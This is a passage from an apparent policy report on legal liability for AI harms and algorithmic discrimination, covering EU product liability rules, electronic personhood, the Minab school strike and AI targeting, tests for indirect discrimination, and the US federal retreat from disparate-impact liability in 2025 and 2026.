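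The panel and the parliamentary committee disagree less than they seem to, because the panel asks whether judges could settle a dispute and the committee asks who would end up paying. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the panel expects liability to be allocated mainly by contract, and by negligence where no contract allocates it. The bookkeeper, for example, has no contract with either company. Even where there is a contract, such as one between a software company and a small charity, a court can easily enforce it and the charity may still bear a loss it could not have prevented.

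Public bodies in Britain also have a duty that they cannot pass to a supplier. In *Tameside* (1976), the House of Lords held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* traces public bodies' "duty of inquiry" to this case. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* applies the duty to councils, and warns that an authority that cannot explain the origin, relevance or quality of important data may have trouble defending its decision.

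Suppose a British benefits officer receives a list of claims scored as suspicious, with no reasons given, as Dutch officials did in the childcare benefits scandal. The officer has to read each file carefully, but someone in the department should also find out what the scores are based on and how often they are wrong. The Court of Appeal made a similar demand under equality law in a 2020 facial recognition case. South Wales Police had never satisfied itself that its software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias, and the manufacturer had kept the training data confidential. The judges understood the manufacturer's commercial reasons but held that the police still had to meet their own equality duty.

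This approach is useful because responsibility arises before anyone relies on the software. It is less useful for compensation, because a claimant who wins usually gets a new decision and no money. Courts also give public bodies considerable freedom to decide how much inquiry is enough, and the *Tameside* duty does not bind private employers like the bookkeeper's.

### Shared or strict liability

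If several companies are each liable for the full amount, the bookkeeper can recover everything from the employer without working out which company caused the error. The employer can then claim a share from the vendor. The GDPR works this way when more than one organisation is responsible for damage caused by the same unlawful processing of personal data. Strict liability goes further, because the victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The companies know more than she does about how to prevent errors, and having to pay for every error gives them a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent them.

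The main objection is that strict liability needs a clearly defined harm. A burn from a faulty battery is easy to recognise, but it is hard to tell which of the 300 people rejected that afternoon were harmed, because most would not have got the job anyway. If the bookkeeper had a one in ten chance of a job worth €30,000 more to her than her current one, she lost about €3,000, which might not cover a lawyer's fees. Companies may also treat compensation as a running cost and leave the software unchanged.

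The EU has adopted strict liability for AI, but not for this kind of harm. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. If a product is defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, its manufacturer must compensate those it harms, even if nobody was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and, in some technically complex cases, presume that the product was defective or caused the damage.

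The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. According to its preamble, discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses do not by themselves create liability under the directive, though people can still claim for them under other laws. A patient injured because defective diagnostic software missed a tumour could claim under the directive, but the bookkeeper could not claim for the lost job. If the rejection made her clinically depressed, she would still have to show that the software was unsafe and not just unfair.

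A second directive would have helped her more. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make it easier to prove that a company at fault had caused harm through AI. It would have let courts order providers and deployers to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had led to the system's output. When it announced the proposal, the Commission gave the example of someone who suffers discrimination in recruitment that involves AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

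Wendehorst's *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* argued after the Commission's first AI proposals in 2021 that liability law needs to address risks to fundamental rights as well as risks to safety. The EU has now updated its rules for safety risks but left risks to fundamental rights to older laws. A rejected applicant in Europe can still sue the employer under equality law, or claim compensation under the GDPR if someone handled her data unlawfully. But no European equivalent of Mobley's agency theory clearly lets her bring a discrimination claim against the vendor.

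### The AI as a legal person

A legislature could also make the AI itself liable. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. There is a precedent in companies, which are legal persons even though they have no minds. If each screening system had to hold insurance, the bookkeeper could sue the system and collect from its insurer, without working out how much the recruiter, the employer and the vendor had each contributed. Having a single defendant will become more attractive as AI agents act for longer without supervision, sometimes through several companies at once.

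HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* explains that AI currently has no legal personality under English law, so liability has to fall on people or organisations.

In a speech to AI scientists on 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV gave the main moral objection to granting AI systems rights or legal personhood, warning that it risks obscuring human responsibility. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, and that the world now needs institutions to put well-known ethical principles into practice (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, October 2026).

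Accepting this argument does not require religious belief. An AI system would own only what people gave it, so a vendor could make its riskiest software an "electronic person" with €50,000 of insurance and keep the profits. Unlike a company's owners, the system would not fear bankruptcy, and the bookkeeper would not learn who had chosen to train it on biased data. The insurance is the valuable part of the proposal, and a legislature could require the vendor to buy it without creating a new kind of legal person.

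Companies also obscure responsibility, so the law sometimes holds directors liable too. It could do the same for the owners of an AI system, but it would then need to identify the responsible people, which personhood was supposed to make unnecessary. The pope's warning is less convincing about rights. Animals have legal protection from cruelty without being liable for anything, so a law that protected AI systems from abuse would not have to relieve anyone of responsibility for what the systems do.

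### The strike on a school in Minab

In February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Newsweek, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press accounts citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

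Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026).

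A human may well have made the final decision, but that does little to settle who is responsible. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but several teams presumably worked at once, so this figure doesn't show how long an officer spent on the school. If an old record still listed the building as a military site, an officer could have read the whole file carefully and still approved the strike. In that case, the people who could have prevented the deaths were those who should have updated the record or acted on the warnings, and blaming only the officer would put that officer in a moral crumple zone.

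Palantir's denial is compatible with most of the press accounts, because software that correctly passes on an outdated record has not malfunctioned. The software may still have contributed to the harm if it presented old information as current or produced targets faster than staff could check them. A lack of evidence against the software is also weaker support for the denial while the investigators' findings remain secret. The accounts by unnamed officials are limited as evidence too, since the officials may have their own reasons to blame a machine or another department.

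The families are unlikely to get an answer by suing in the United States, because the statute that allows negligence suits against the federal government excludes both combat activities and claims that arise abroad. The official investigation is therefore the main way to hold anyone to account. To be useful, its published findings would have to include who last checked the record of the building, who received the warnings, what Maven displayed, and how much time and authority the officer had to refuse.

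## Discrimination by algorithm as a violation of rights

The screening software that rejected the bookkeeper gave lower scores to people with long careers. Suppose its maker notices this in a routine test. The engineers can log it as an ordinary defect, and the company can decide whether a fix is worth the money, with no say for the bookkeeper. The company might wait for the next release, or leave the fault alone because the software does well on applicants as a whole.

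If the low score violated her right not to suffer age discrimination, she has a claim of her own, however well the software treats everyone else. A specific party, usually the employer, owes her a duty not to discriminate. Once there is enough evidence that the software puts older applicants at a disadvantage, the employer has to justify that disadvantage. If it cannot, she can demand a remedy such as compensation, even if the employer later fixes the software.

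The EU's AI Act largely treats bias as a defect. Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against them. Authorities will presume that providers who follow the official technical standards comply with the Act's requirements for these systems. *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025) points out that this presumption does not extend to equality law. An employer could therefore buy software that passed the standards' bias tests and still lose a discrimination case.

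Some biased outputs are defects rather than violations of rights. A dictation app that mishears people who talk fast works badly for them, but talking fast is not a legally protected characteristic, and they lose little by typing instead.

### A new right, or an old right and a new tool

A "right against algorithmic discrimination" can mean a new right, or the existing right against discrimination, which still applies when an employer uses software. The Finnish tribunal needed only the existing right to rule on the refused loan. A new right would have to protect people whom equality law leaves out, or give people something equality law does not, such as an explanation of their score.

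Lawmakers and officials have seldom gone that far, as six texts show. Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights dates from 2000 and does not mention algorithms. Lacroix (2020) wrote *Preventing discrimination caused by the use of artificial intelligence* for the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Spain's Charter of Digital Rights both date from 2021, and the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022. The Council of Europe (2024) then opened a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature.

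| Text | Key phrase | Whom it binds | Can a person enforce it? | Do unintended effects count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Charter, Article 21 | "any ground such as sex, race, colour" | EU institutions, member states when they apply EU law, and sometimes private parties | Yes, in court | Yes, under the case law |
| Lacroix's report | "whether or not this is its express aim" | Nobody | No | Yes |
| UNESCO's Recommendation | "all reasonable efforts" to avoid discriminatory outcomes | Nobody | No | Yes |
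| Spain's Charter | "whatever its origin, cause or nature" (translated) | Nobody | No | Probably |
| US Blueprint | "unjustified different treatment or impacts" | Nobody | No | Yes |
| Framework Convention | "fair, just and equitable outcomes" | States that ratify it, once it is in force | Not yet, and then mainly through national law | Yes, according to its explanatory report |

The texts that mention algorithms most directly cannot be enforced. Spain's Charter states that it has no legal force and does not try to create new fundamental rights. The wording of UNESCO's Recommendation is also weak, because a company could make all reasonable efforts to avoid discrimination, discriminate anyway, and still comply.

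Article 21 is the only one of the six that a person can rely on in court today. It mainly binds public bodies, but in *Egenberger* (2018) the CJEU let a job applicant invoke it against a church organisation, in a field that EU law already covered. Most cases depend on the more detailed equality directives. *Bias and discrimination in artificial intelligence systems, causes and legal responses* (Aventin Casanova, 2025) explains that a claimant does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate.

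### The treaty and the Blueprint

Article 10 of the Framework Convention requires states to ensure that activities involving AI respect the prohibition of discrimination "as provided under applicable international and domestic law". The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) confirms that this refers to existing human rights law. The report also tells states to address bias that enters a system "intentionally or inadvertently".

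The article's second paragraph is more ambitious. States undertake to adopt or keep measures "aimed at overcoming inequalities", and according to the Council of Europe it is not enough to forbid treating people worse without good reason. But this commitment applies only "in line with" the human rights obligations states already have, so a government could probably defend doing little more than before.

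The larger gap in the treaty concerns private companies. The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but each state may choose how to deal with the rest of the private sector. According to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Norway will apply the treaty's principles to private companies, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary under the explanatory report.

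The treaty is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and takes effect just over three months after the fifth. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. The EU is not a member state, so three of the four missing ratifications must still come from member states. Even once the treaty is in force, no international court will hear complaints under it. States will report to a conference of the parties and must each set up an independent body to oversee compliance.

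Lacroix had wanted governments to notify parliament before using such technology and to record its use in a public register. Xenidis notes that the treaty requires neither.

The American Blueprint says plainly, "You should not face discrimination by algorithms", and urges designers, developers and deployers to take "proactive and continuous measures" against it. The HR Policy Association, which represents heads of human resources at large employers, observed that the document only offered principles to "help guide" the use of automated systems, which was less than the White House had first called for.

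President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 built on the Blueprint. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and a further order in the Federal Register (2025) required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 did not mention discrimination, according to lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Plan Ditches Worker Protections, Keeps Training Focus* (2025). The Blueprint is now an archived document.

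*Governing* described the change as scrapping protections against biased algorithms. That is a fair account of federal policy, but an executive order cannot repeal a civil rights statute. *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies Not People*, by the privacy group EPIC, similarly notes that a later White House framework does not by itself change federal or state law. Derek Mobley's case against Workday rests on statutes from 1964, 1967 and 1990. With the Blueprint gone, applicants like him lost a statement of support, but no claim that they could have brought in court.

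### How discrimination enters a system

Skewed data can make software discriminate. Amazon spent years on a recruiting tool that learned from a decade of CVs sent to the company, most of them from men. Lacroix reports that Amazon dropped the tool because it showed gender bias.

Accurate data does not prevent discrimination if the software predicts the wrong thing. American hospitals chose patients for extra care using an algorithm that predicted each patient's costs, because costs are easier to find in the records than illness. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score, because less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

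Proxies are a third source of algorithmic discrimination. In March 2019 the US housing department charged Facebook with discrimination partly because its advertising platform let landlords hide adverts from users interested in "hijab fashion" or "Hispanic culture". Facebook agreed to change its platform. But Lacroix cites research in which adverts for low-paid work, such as cleaning and taxi driving, still went disproportionately to minorities even when advertisers had not targeted those groups.

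Finally, a system can learn from the results of its own past decisions. Suppose a benefits office checks 200 families in one district and 100 in another, and one family in ten in each district has made a mistake. Inspectors find 20 mistakes in the first district and 10 in the second. If the office uses a model that learns from these totals, it will send twice as many inspectors to the first district as to the second next year, and they will again find twice as many mistakes there. The figures will seem to confirm the model, although families in the two districts are equally likely to make mistakes.

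A landlord who ticks a box to avoid Muslim tenants probably intends to discriminate. In the other examples, it would be hard to find anyone who decided to treat a group worse. Equality law covers such cases mainly through the ban on indirect discrimination.

### The test for indirect discrimination

Under the EU directives, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at "a particular disadvantage", unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. American law on disparate impact follows similar steps, though the federal government has retreated from enforcing it.

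Take an employer whose software chooses whom to interview. It selects 100 of 200 men, or 50%, and 70 of 200 women, or 35%. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives

0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70.

In 1978, American agencies adopted the *four-fifths rule*, a guide under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of an unequal effect. The employer would have had to select 80 women to reach a ratio of 0.8.

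The rule is only a guide. With only 20 men and 20 women, the same ratio could easily arise by chance. The rule can also miss a large disparity when most people pass. If 196 of 200 men and 160 of 200 women pass a first screening, the ratio is about 0.82, but the software has rejected 4 men and 40 women. European law has no fixed threshold.

A rule with an unequal effect can still be justified, so the next step is to examine the reason for it. Suppose the software takes points off for career breaks, which more women than men have had, and the employer argues that people with unbroken careers stay longer. Keeping staff is a legitimate aim, but the employer needs evidence that career breaks predict resignations in the job it is filling, and a claim in the vendor's brochure is not enough. If people with career breaks stay just as long, the rule does not serve its purpose and the defence fails.

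Suppose instead that career breaks do predict resignations slightly. The employer might still be able to achieve its aim with less harm to women, for example by counting years of relevant experience and ignoring the breaks between them. If that selects 90 men and 80 women for interview, the ratio rises to 0.89 with the same number of interviews. If the people it hires this way also stay as long, taking points off for career breaks was unnecessary. In the EU, necessity is part of the employer's justification, whereas in the United States the applicant normally has to identify an alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

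An employer can test such an alternative by running the same 400 applications through the software again, but the applicant has no access to the program, which is held by the employer or the vendor.

Real cases seldom have such clear figures. The Dutch agency that pays student grants used a risk profile to choose whom to investigate for fraud. It later acknowledged that students with a non-European migration background received higher risk scores and more home visits, which Xenidis classes as indirect discrimination. Catching fraud is a legitimate aim too, so the outcome of the test would depend on whether the profile found more fraud than, say, random visits.

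### Groups that the law does not name

The EU's equality directives protect people on six grounds: sex, racial or ethnic origin, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, and age. Xenidis points out that the directives do not cover age, disability, sexual orientation or religion when people buy goods and services, although national law may.

The directives do not cover discrimination based on poverty, which matters because governments often use these systems to look for fraud among people on benefits. Belgium stopped using one such system, OASIS, in 2023 after researchers exposed a risk that it discriminated against the poor. In France, 15 organisations have challenged the risk score that the family benefits agency uses to decide whom to investigate. They object to its effects on poor people and women, among others. The effect on women is easier to challenge under the directives,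 even if the model is really picking out people with little money.

An open list of protected grounds could help. Article 21 of the Charter forbids discrimination on "any ground such as" those it names, which include property and social origin. Xenidis thinks such lists give judges more flexibility with algorithms. Article 21 may give them less than its wording suggests, because the CJEU has been reluctant to use the Charter to add to the grounds listed in the directives. In *Kaltoft* (2014), it held that EU law contains no general ban on obesity discrimination at work, although obesity can sometimes amount to a disability. The European Convention on Human Rights also has an open list, but its main equality article applies only where another Convention right is at stake. A later protocol removes that limit for the countries that have ratified it.

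Software can also disadvantage groups that nobody has thought of, such as people who apply for loans after midnight on an old phone. Protecting all of them would be hard because every selection disadvantages some group, such as people who make spelling mistakes. A right that covered every group would amount to a right to a sensible decision. Such a right may be worth having, and it resembles Huq's proposal, but it has little to do with the history of exclusion that led legislators to name sex and race in discrimination law.

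### Combinations of traits

A system can pass the test for women and for an ethnic minority and still fail women from that minority. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply for a job:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Majority** | 50 of 100 | 48 of 100 | 98 of 200 |
| **Minority** | 48 of 100 | 34 of 100 | 82 of 200 |
| **Total** | 98 of 200 | 82 of 200 | 180 of 400 |

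Women succeed at 0.84 times the rate of men (82 ÷ 98), and minority applicants succeed at 0.84 times the rate of majority applicants, so neither ratio falls below 0.8. But minority women succeed at only 0.68 times the rate of majority men.

Lawyers call this *intersectional* discrimination, and European law offers poor protection against it. In *Parris* (2016), an Irish lecturer could not get a survivor's pension for his partner because they had not formed a civil partnership before he turned 60, although Ireland did not recognise same-sex partnerships until later. The CJEU found no discrimination by sexual orientation or by age, and held that combining the two grounds could not create a new category of discrimination. The EU's 2023 directive on equal pay does cover combined grounds, and Xenidis wants member states to extend this approach to AI.

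The issue is more pressing with software because a model can add up or combine many traits in a single score. The Finnish tribunal found discrimination on several grounds at once, but its case was easier than the one in the table, because each trait alone would have lowered the applicant's score.

### Proxies between direct and indirect discrimination

A lender that uses postcodes may be applying the same rule to everyone, which could be indirect discrimination, or using postcodes as a proxy for ethnic origin, which could be direct discrimination. The distinction matters in EU law because a company can justify indirect discrimination with any good enough reason, whereas direct discrimination is unlawful outside a short list of exceptions.

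*CHEZ* (2015) shows how hard it can be to tell direct from indirect discrimination. A Bulgarian electricity company usually mounted its meters about 1.7 metres up, but in a mostly Roma district it mounted them at least six metres up to prevent tampering. The CJEU held that this was direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons relating to ethnic origin. Otherwise it might be indirect discrimination, and the Bulgarian court would have to ask whether the company could have prevented tampering in a less offensive way. The shopkeeper who complained was not Roma, but the CJEU held that she could still bring a claim because the measure harmed her along with her neighbours.

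A court can ask why a company put its meters on posts, but it is less clear what counts as the reason when a model gives a district a lower score. Xenidis expects judges to treat most proxies as indirect discrimination unless they are "inextricably" linked to a protected characteristic, as pregnancy is to sex. Aventin Casanova goes further, calling it a clear case of direct discrimination when a hiring model has learned from past appointments to rank women lower than equally qualified men.

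Whether a hiring model discriminates directly or indirectly probably depends on what it has learned. If it subtracts points for the word "women's" on a CV, as in "women's football team", the discrimination is hard to call indirect. If it subtracts points for career breaks, many men lose points too, and the ordinary test for indirect discrimination fits. The hardest model to classify uses 200 inputs that are each only loosely related to sex but together identify almost every woman. A judge who examines the inputs one by one may not find any that is inextricably linked to sex, even though the score as a whole works much like one based on sex itself.

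The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States*, adopted on 4 March 2026, recognises discrimination "by proxy" but does not settle whether it is direct or indirect discrimination. The recommendation is not binding, as the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* notes.

### Whether existing law is enough

People who think existing law suffices can point to the Finnish ruling. Equality law covers results regardless of the tool that produced them, and judges have decades of experience with it. The Framework Convention's drafters also considered existing human rights law "a solid legal basis".

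A special right could protect fewer people. Xenidis notes that simple rule-based programs can discriminate without meeting the legal definition of AI. If a right covered only AI, an applicant rejected by a learning system would be better protected than one rejected by a spreadsheet with the same effect, and companies would have a reason to argue that their systems are not AI.

People can seldom use their right to non-discrimination when algorithms make the decisions. A woman who sees a landlord turn her away and then let the flat to a man has some reason to suspect discrimination, but someone who is never shown a job advert has no reason to suspect it. Xenidis uses Milano and Prunkl's term "epistemic fragmentation" for the way such systems isolate people, so that they cannot compare their treatment with anyone else's. Equality bodies, the public agencies that help victims of discrimination,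 often learn about a system only from journalists or campaigners. There are still very few cases about algorithms, and lawyers often argue them under data protection law.

This reply is convincing that people lack information, but it is a weak argument for a new right. A person who does not know that software scored her cannot invoke a new right any more than the existing one. Duties to disclose and test such systems would help her more, as would an agency that can investigate without her complaint. Some equality bodies can already go to court without an identified victim, and Finland's ombudsman can compel public authorities to provide information.

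The Council of Europe's recommendation mostly takes this approach. It recommends that states consider letting equality bodies test AI systems, and that they give these bodies the power to sue in their own name where national law allows it. It also suggests that states assess strict liability for discrimination by AI, which would help someone like the bookkeeper. The AI Act gives bodies that protect fundamental rights access to documents about high-risk systems. But the EU has postponed the rules that require most of those documents, so many need not exist before December 2027.

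Better information would not help people whom discrimination law does not cover. If a benefits office published a formula that took points off for being poor, a claimant would know why she had lost points but might still have no case under the EU directives. Legislators can close that gap by adding to the list of protected grounds, as France did in 2016 for people whose economic situation makes them vulnerable. Such a change also protects claimants when the decision is made without software, by officials who distrust the poor.

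## Whether an unequal outcome is a wrong without intent

Under a ban on indirect discrimination, an employer can be liable if its software disadvantages women, even if nobody at the company intended it. The United States adopted this principle in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Duke Power had required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test for certain jobs. This requirement disproportionately excluded Black workers and had little to do with job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company, reasoning that Congress was concerned with consequences as well as motives.

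Since April 2025 the federal government has been trying to limit liability to intentional discrimination. Supporters and opponents of this change both say they are defending equal treatment.

### The case for judging by effects

Software has no motives for a court to examine. *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, an article by the American campaign group Free Press, points out that most models are not designed to discriminate but reflect their data and people's design choices. If a hiring model learns from past appointments to mark down graduates of women's colleges, a court will not find an engineer who intended that result.

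Proxies make intent harder to find. Government lawyers accept that a lender who picks a neutral criterion *because* it tracks race discriminates intentionally, but a model picks up proxies during training without anyone choosing them. Opponents of liability based on effects alone reply that judges have long experience of exposing pretexts. But a pretext is a false reason that hides the real one, and if a model is trained to predict resignations and does so, the stated reason for using it is true.

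The other argument concerns the incentive to test. Suppose two employers use the same screening tool. One tests it, finds that it rejects far more women than men, and keeps using it, while the other never tests it. If only intent counts, the second employer is safer because it has no test results for a plaintiff to use against it. If effects count, both can be liable, and the employer that tested at least had the chance to fix the tool before anyone sued.

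A legislature can order companies to look for bias, as the EU has done for high-risk systems, so some supporters of an effects test overstate their case when they say that only such a test gives companies a reason to look. But a company that only had to test for bias could file the results and change nothing.

### The case for judging by intent

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, makes the opposing case in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*. It argues, among other things, that gaps between groups have many innocent causes. Suppose a bank approves 80% of applicants with a steady income and 40% of those without, regardless of group. If 70% of group A and 50% of group B have steady incomes, the bank will approve 68% of group A and 60% of group B. The bank has applied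 the same rule to every applicant, and the gap comes from the labour market.

Nearly every rule affects some groups differently from others. The FTC cites the law professor Gail Heriot, who has promised $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who can name a job qualification, from a real case, that has no unequal effect on any racial, religious, national or sex group, but nobody has done so. If every employer is open to challenge, regulators can choose their targets for political reasons.

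The central objection is that companies will protect themselves by balancing their results, and so discriminate on purpose. In New Haven, Connecticut, the city threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better than others and it feared a lawsuit over the exam's effects. Firefighters who had earned promotion lost it because of the racial pattern in the results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was itself unlawful discrimination, since the city had no strong evidence that it would have been liable for using the exam.

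The FTC also objects that claims based on unequal effects brand people as racists without evidence of a racist motive. Federal employment law already partly addresses this objection by providing different remedies for intentional discrimination and unequal effects. Since 1991, workers have been able to claim compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination but not for unequal effects, for which the usual remedies are back pay and an order to change the practice.

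These arguments are weaker against current law than against a rule that treats every gap as a wrong. A plaintiff has to identify the practice that causes the gap, and the bank above could defend itself by showing that income predicts repayment. Balancing outcomes also doesn't reliably protect companies, contrary to the FTC's view that it is the "one reliable way" to do so. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state had promoted Black candidates at a higher rate than white ones overall, but the Supreme Court still let Black candidates challenge the exam that had excluded them. Defending a justified practice is expensive, however, and a cautious company might balance its numbers to avoid a lawsuit. *Ricci* shows that fear of a lawsuit can have this kind of effect, but one city's decision does not establish how often it does.

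### The federal retreat, 2025 to 2026

The retreat began when President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* on 23 April 2025. He directed agencies to give low priority to claims based on unequal effects and declared a policy of eliminating liability for such effects as far as possible. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order*, the administration also pushed agencies to ask courts to lift existing orders based on that liability. De Kervor and Levine, two lawyers who strongly oppose the change, report that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal employment regulator, closed all its pending effects cases in September 2025.

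The Justice Department then changed its rules for bodies it funds, such as police forces. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids these bodies to discriminate by race, colour or national origin, and the department's regulations had long extended this ban to unintended effects. *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025), effective on 10 December, removed that extension. The department cited the statute's original meaning, constitutional concerns and the cost of compliance.

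Next, on 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that deletes every reference to an "effects test" from its regulation on equal credit. The rule took effect on 21 July. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may disagree with the bureau's reading of the statute.

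In June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued two opinions that supply most of the legal reasoning. The first, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), dated 9 June, concerns the main federal statute on employment discrimination. The office reasons that the constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race and therefore also to pressure employers into doing so, and that the EEOC's approach to effects claims creates this pressure.

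Since Congress wrote effects liability into Title VII in 1991, the office does not say that it has vanished. It reinterprets such liability as a way to "smoke out" hidden intent, and makes three changes:

- An employer need only show that its practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and the like count as job-related unless someone proves otherwise.
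- The applicant must prove that this particular practice caused the gap.
- The applicant must also identify an alternative that causes a smaller gap and serves the employer equally well, including on cost.

The office relies heavily on *Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way. The same justices may extend their reasoning to jobs, so the office's opinion is more than a political statement. But it fits poorly with *Griggs*, in which the employer, Duke Power, lost despite a finding that it had no intent to discriminate. The office answers that the finding was doubtful, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts were suspicious, but the Supreme Court did not rest its decision on that suspicion.

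Three days later, the Office of Legal Counsel issued *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), which concludes from the credit statute's wording that it covers only intentional discrimination. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a discrimination statute covers effects if its text refers to the consequences of actions and if that reading suits its purpose. The employment statute refers to consequences in the phrase "otherwise adversely affect". The credit statute forbids lenders to "discriminate against" applicants and has no such phrase. The office argues that discriminating against people means treating them worse because of a difference one has noticed, and that nobody can do this by accident.

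The FTC followed on 7 August, announcing that it would no longer bring effects claims of any kind. It will still pursue intentional discrimination in lending. Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims* adds that the agency loosened the terms of three earlier settlements involving car dealers.

### What statutes and courts still allow

An agency can decide which cases to bring, but it cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court. The NWLC's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026), by the National Women's Law Center, makes this point about the June opinion on employment. Even the FTC notes that its statement does not override other federal, state or local laws. How much survives differs from field to field:

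| Field | Federal agencies' position | What people can still do in court |
|---|---|---|
| **Employment** | The EEOC has closed its effects cases | Sue over effects under the 1991 statute |
| **Housing** | The housing department has proposed dropping its effects rule | Sue over effects, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 |
| **Credit** | The CFPB and the FTC recognise only intent | Sue, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether effects count |
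| **Federally funded bodies** | The Justice Department and several others have dropped their effects rules | Sue over intent only, under a 2001 Supreme Court ruling |

The administration's legal case is weakest on employment, where the statute contains the words "disparate impact". Derek Mobley's age claim against Workday can also continue without help from the EEOC.

The administration has a better argument on credit. Lina Khan, the FTC's previous chair, said in 2024 that every court to face the question had accepted effects claims in lending. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* contrasts her remark with her successor's view. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that those courts either did not analyse the question or relied on legislators' statements about the statute rather than its text. In 2018 the office advised that the credit statute could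 reasonably cover effects, but it now says that a reasonable reading need not be the best one. De Kervor and Levine cite a case in which a federal appeals court upheld a verdict on effects under both the housing and credit statutes in 2025, and the Supreme Court then declined to hear it.

A pending lawsuit may settle the question for lenders. Two non-profit groups, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued the CFPB in Washington on 27 May 2026 over its credit rule. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule eliminating disparate-impact liability* (2026), they argue that the rule is arbitrary, contrary to the statute and beyond the bureau's powers, that the bureau skipped required procedures, and that its acting director's appointment was invalid. The court could strike down the rule on some of these grounds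 without deciding whether the statute covers effects. The two companies, which Orrick describes as fair lending consultancies, also have a commercial interest, because lenders who need not worry about effects have less reason to hire them.

For federally funded bodies, the change of policy has nearly the same effect as a change in the law. Private individuals have been unable to sue under Title VI over unequal effects alone since 2001, so only agencies could act on them. If a police force adopts software that unintentionally and wrongly flags more Black residents, the Justice Department will no longer investigate it under Title VI.

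The retreat also matters in fields where people can still sue, because a regulator could demand records that a rejected applicant never sees. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintended bias. De Kervor and Levine advise them to continue, particularly with AI tools.

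### Colorado's first law

Colorado tried to make companies prevent unequal effects. Its 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, defined *algorithmic discrimination* as any condition in which the use of an AI system results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic. The Act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of such discrimination. A company that carried out the required assessments and disclosures would have been presumed to have taken such care.

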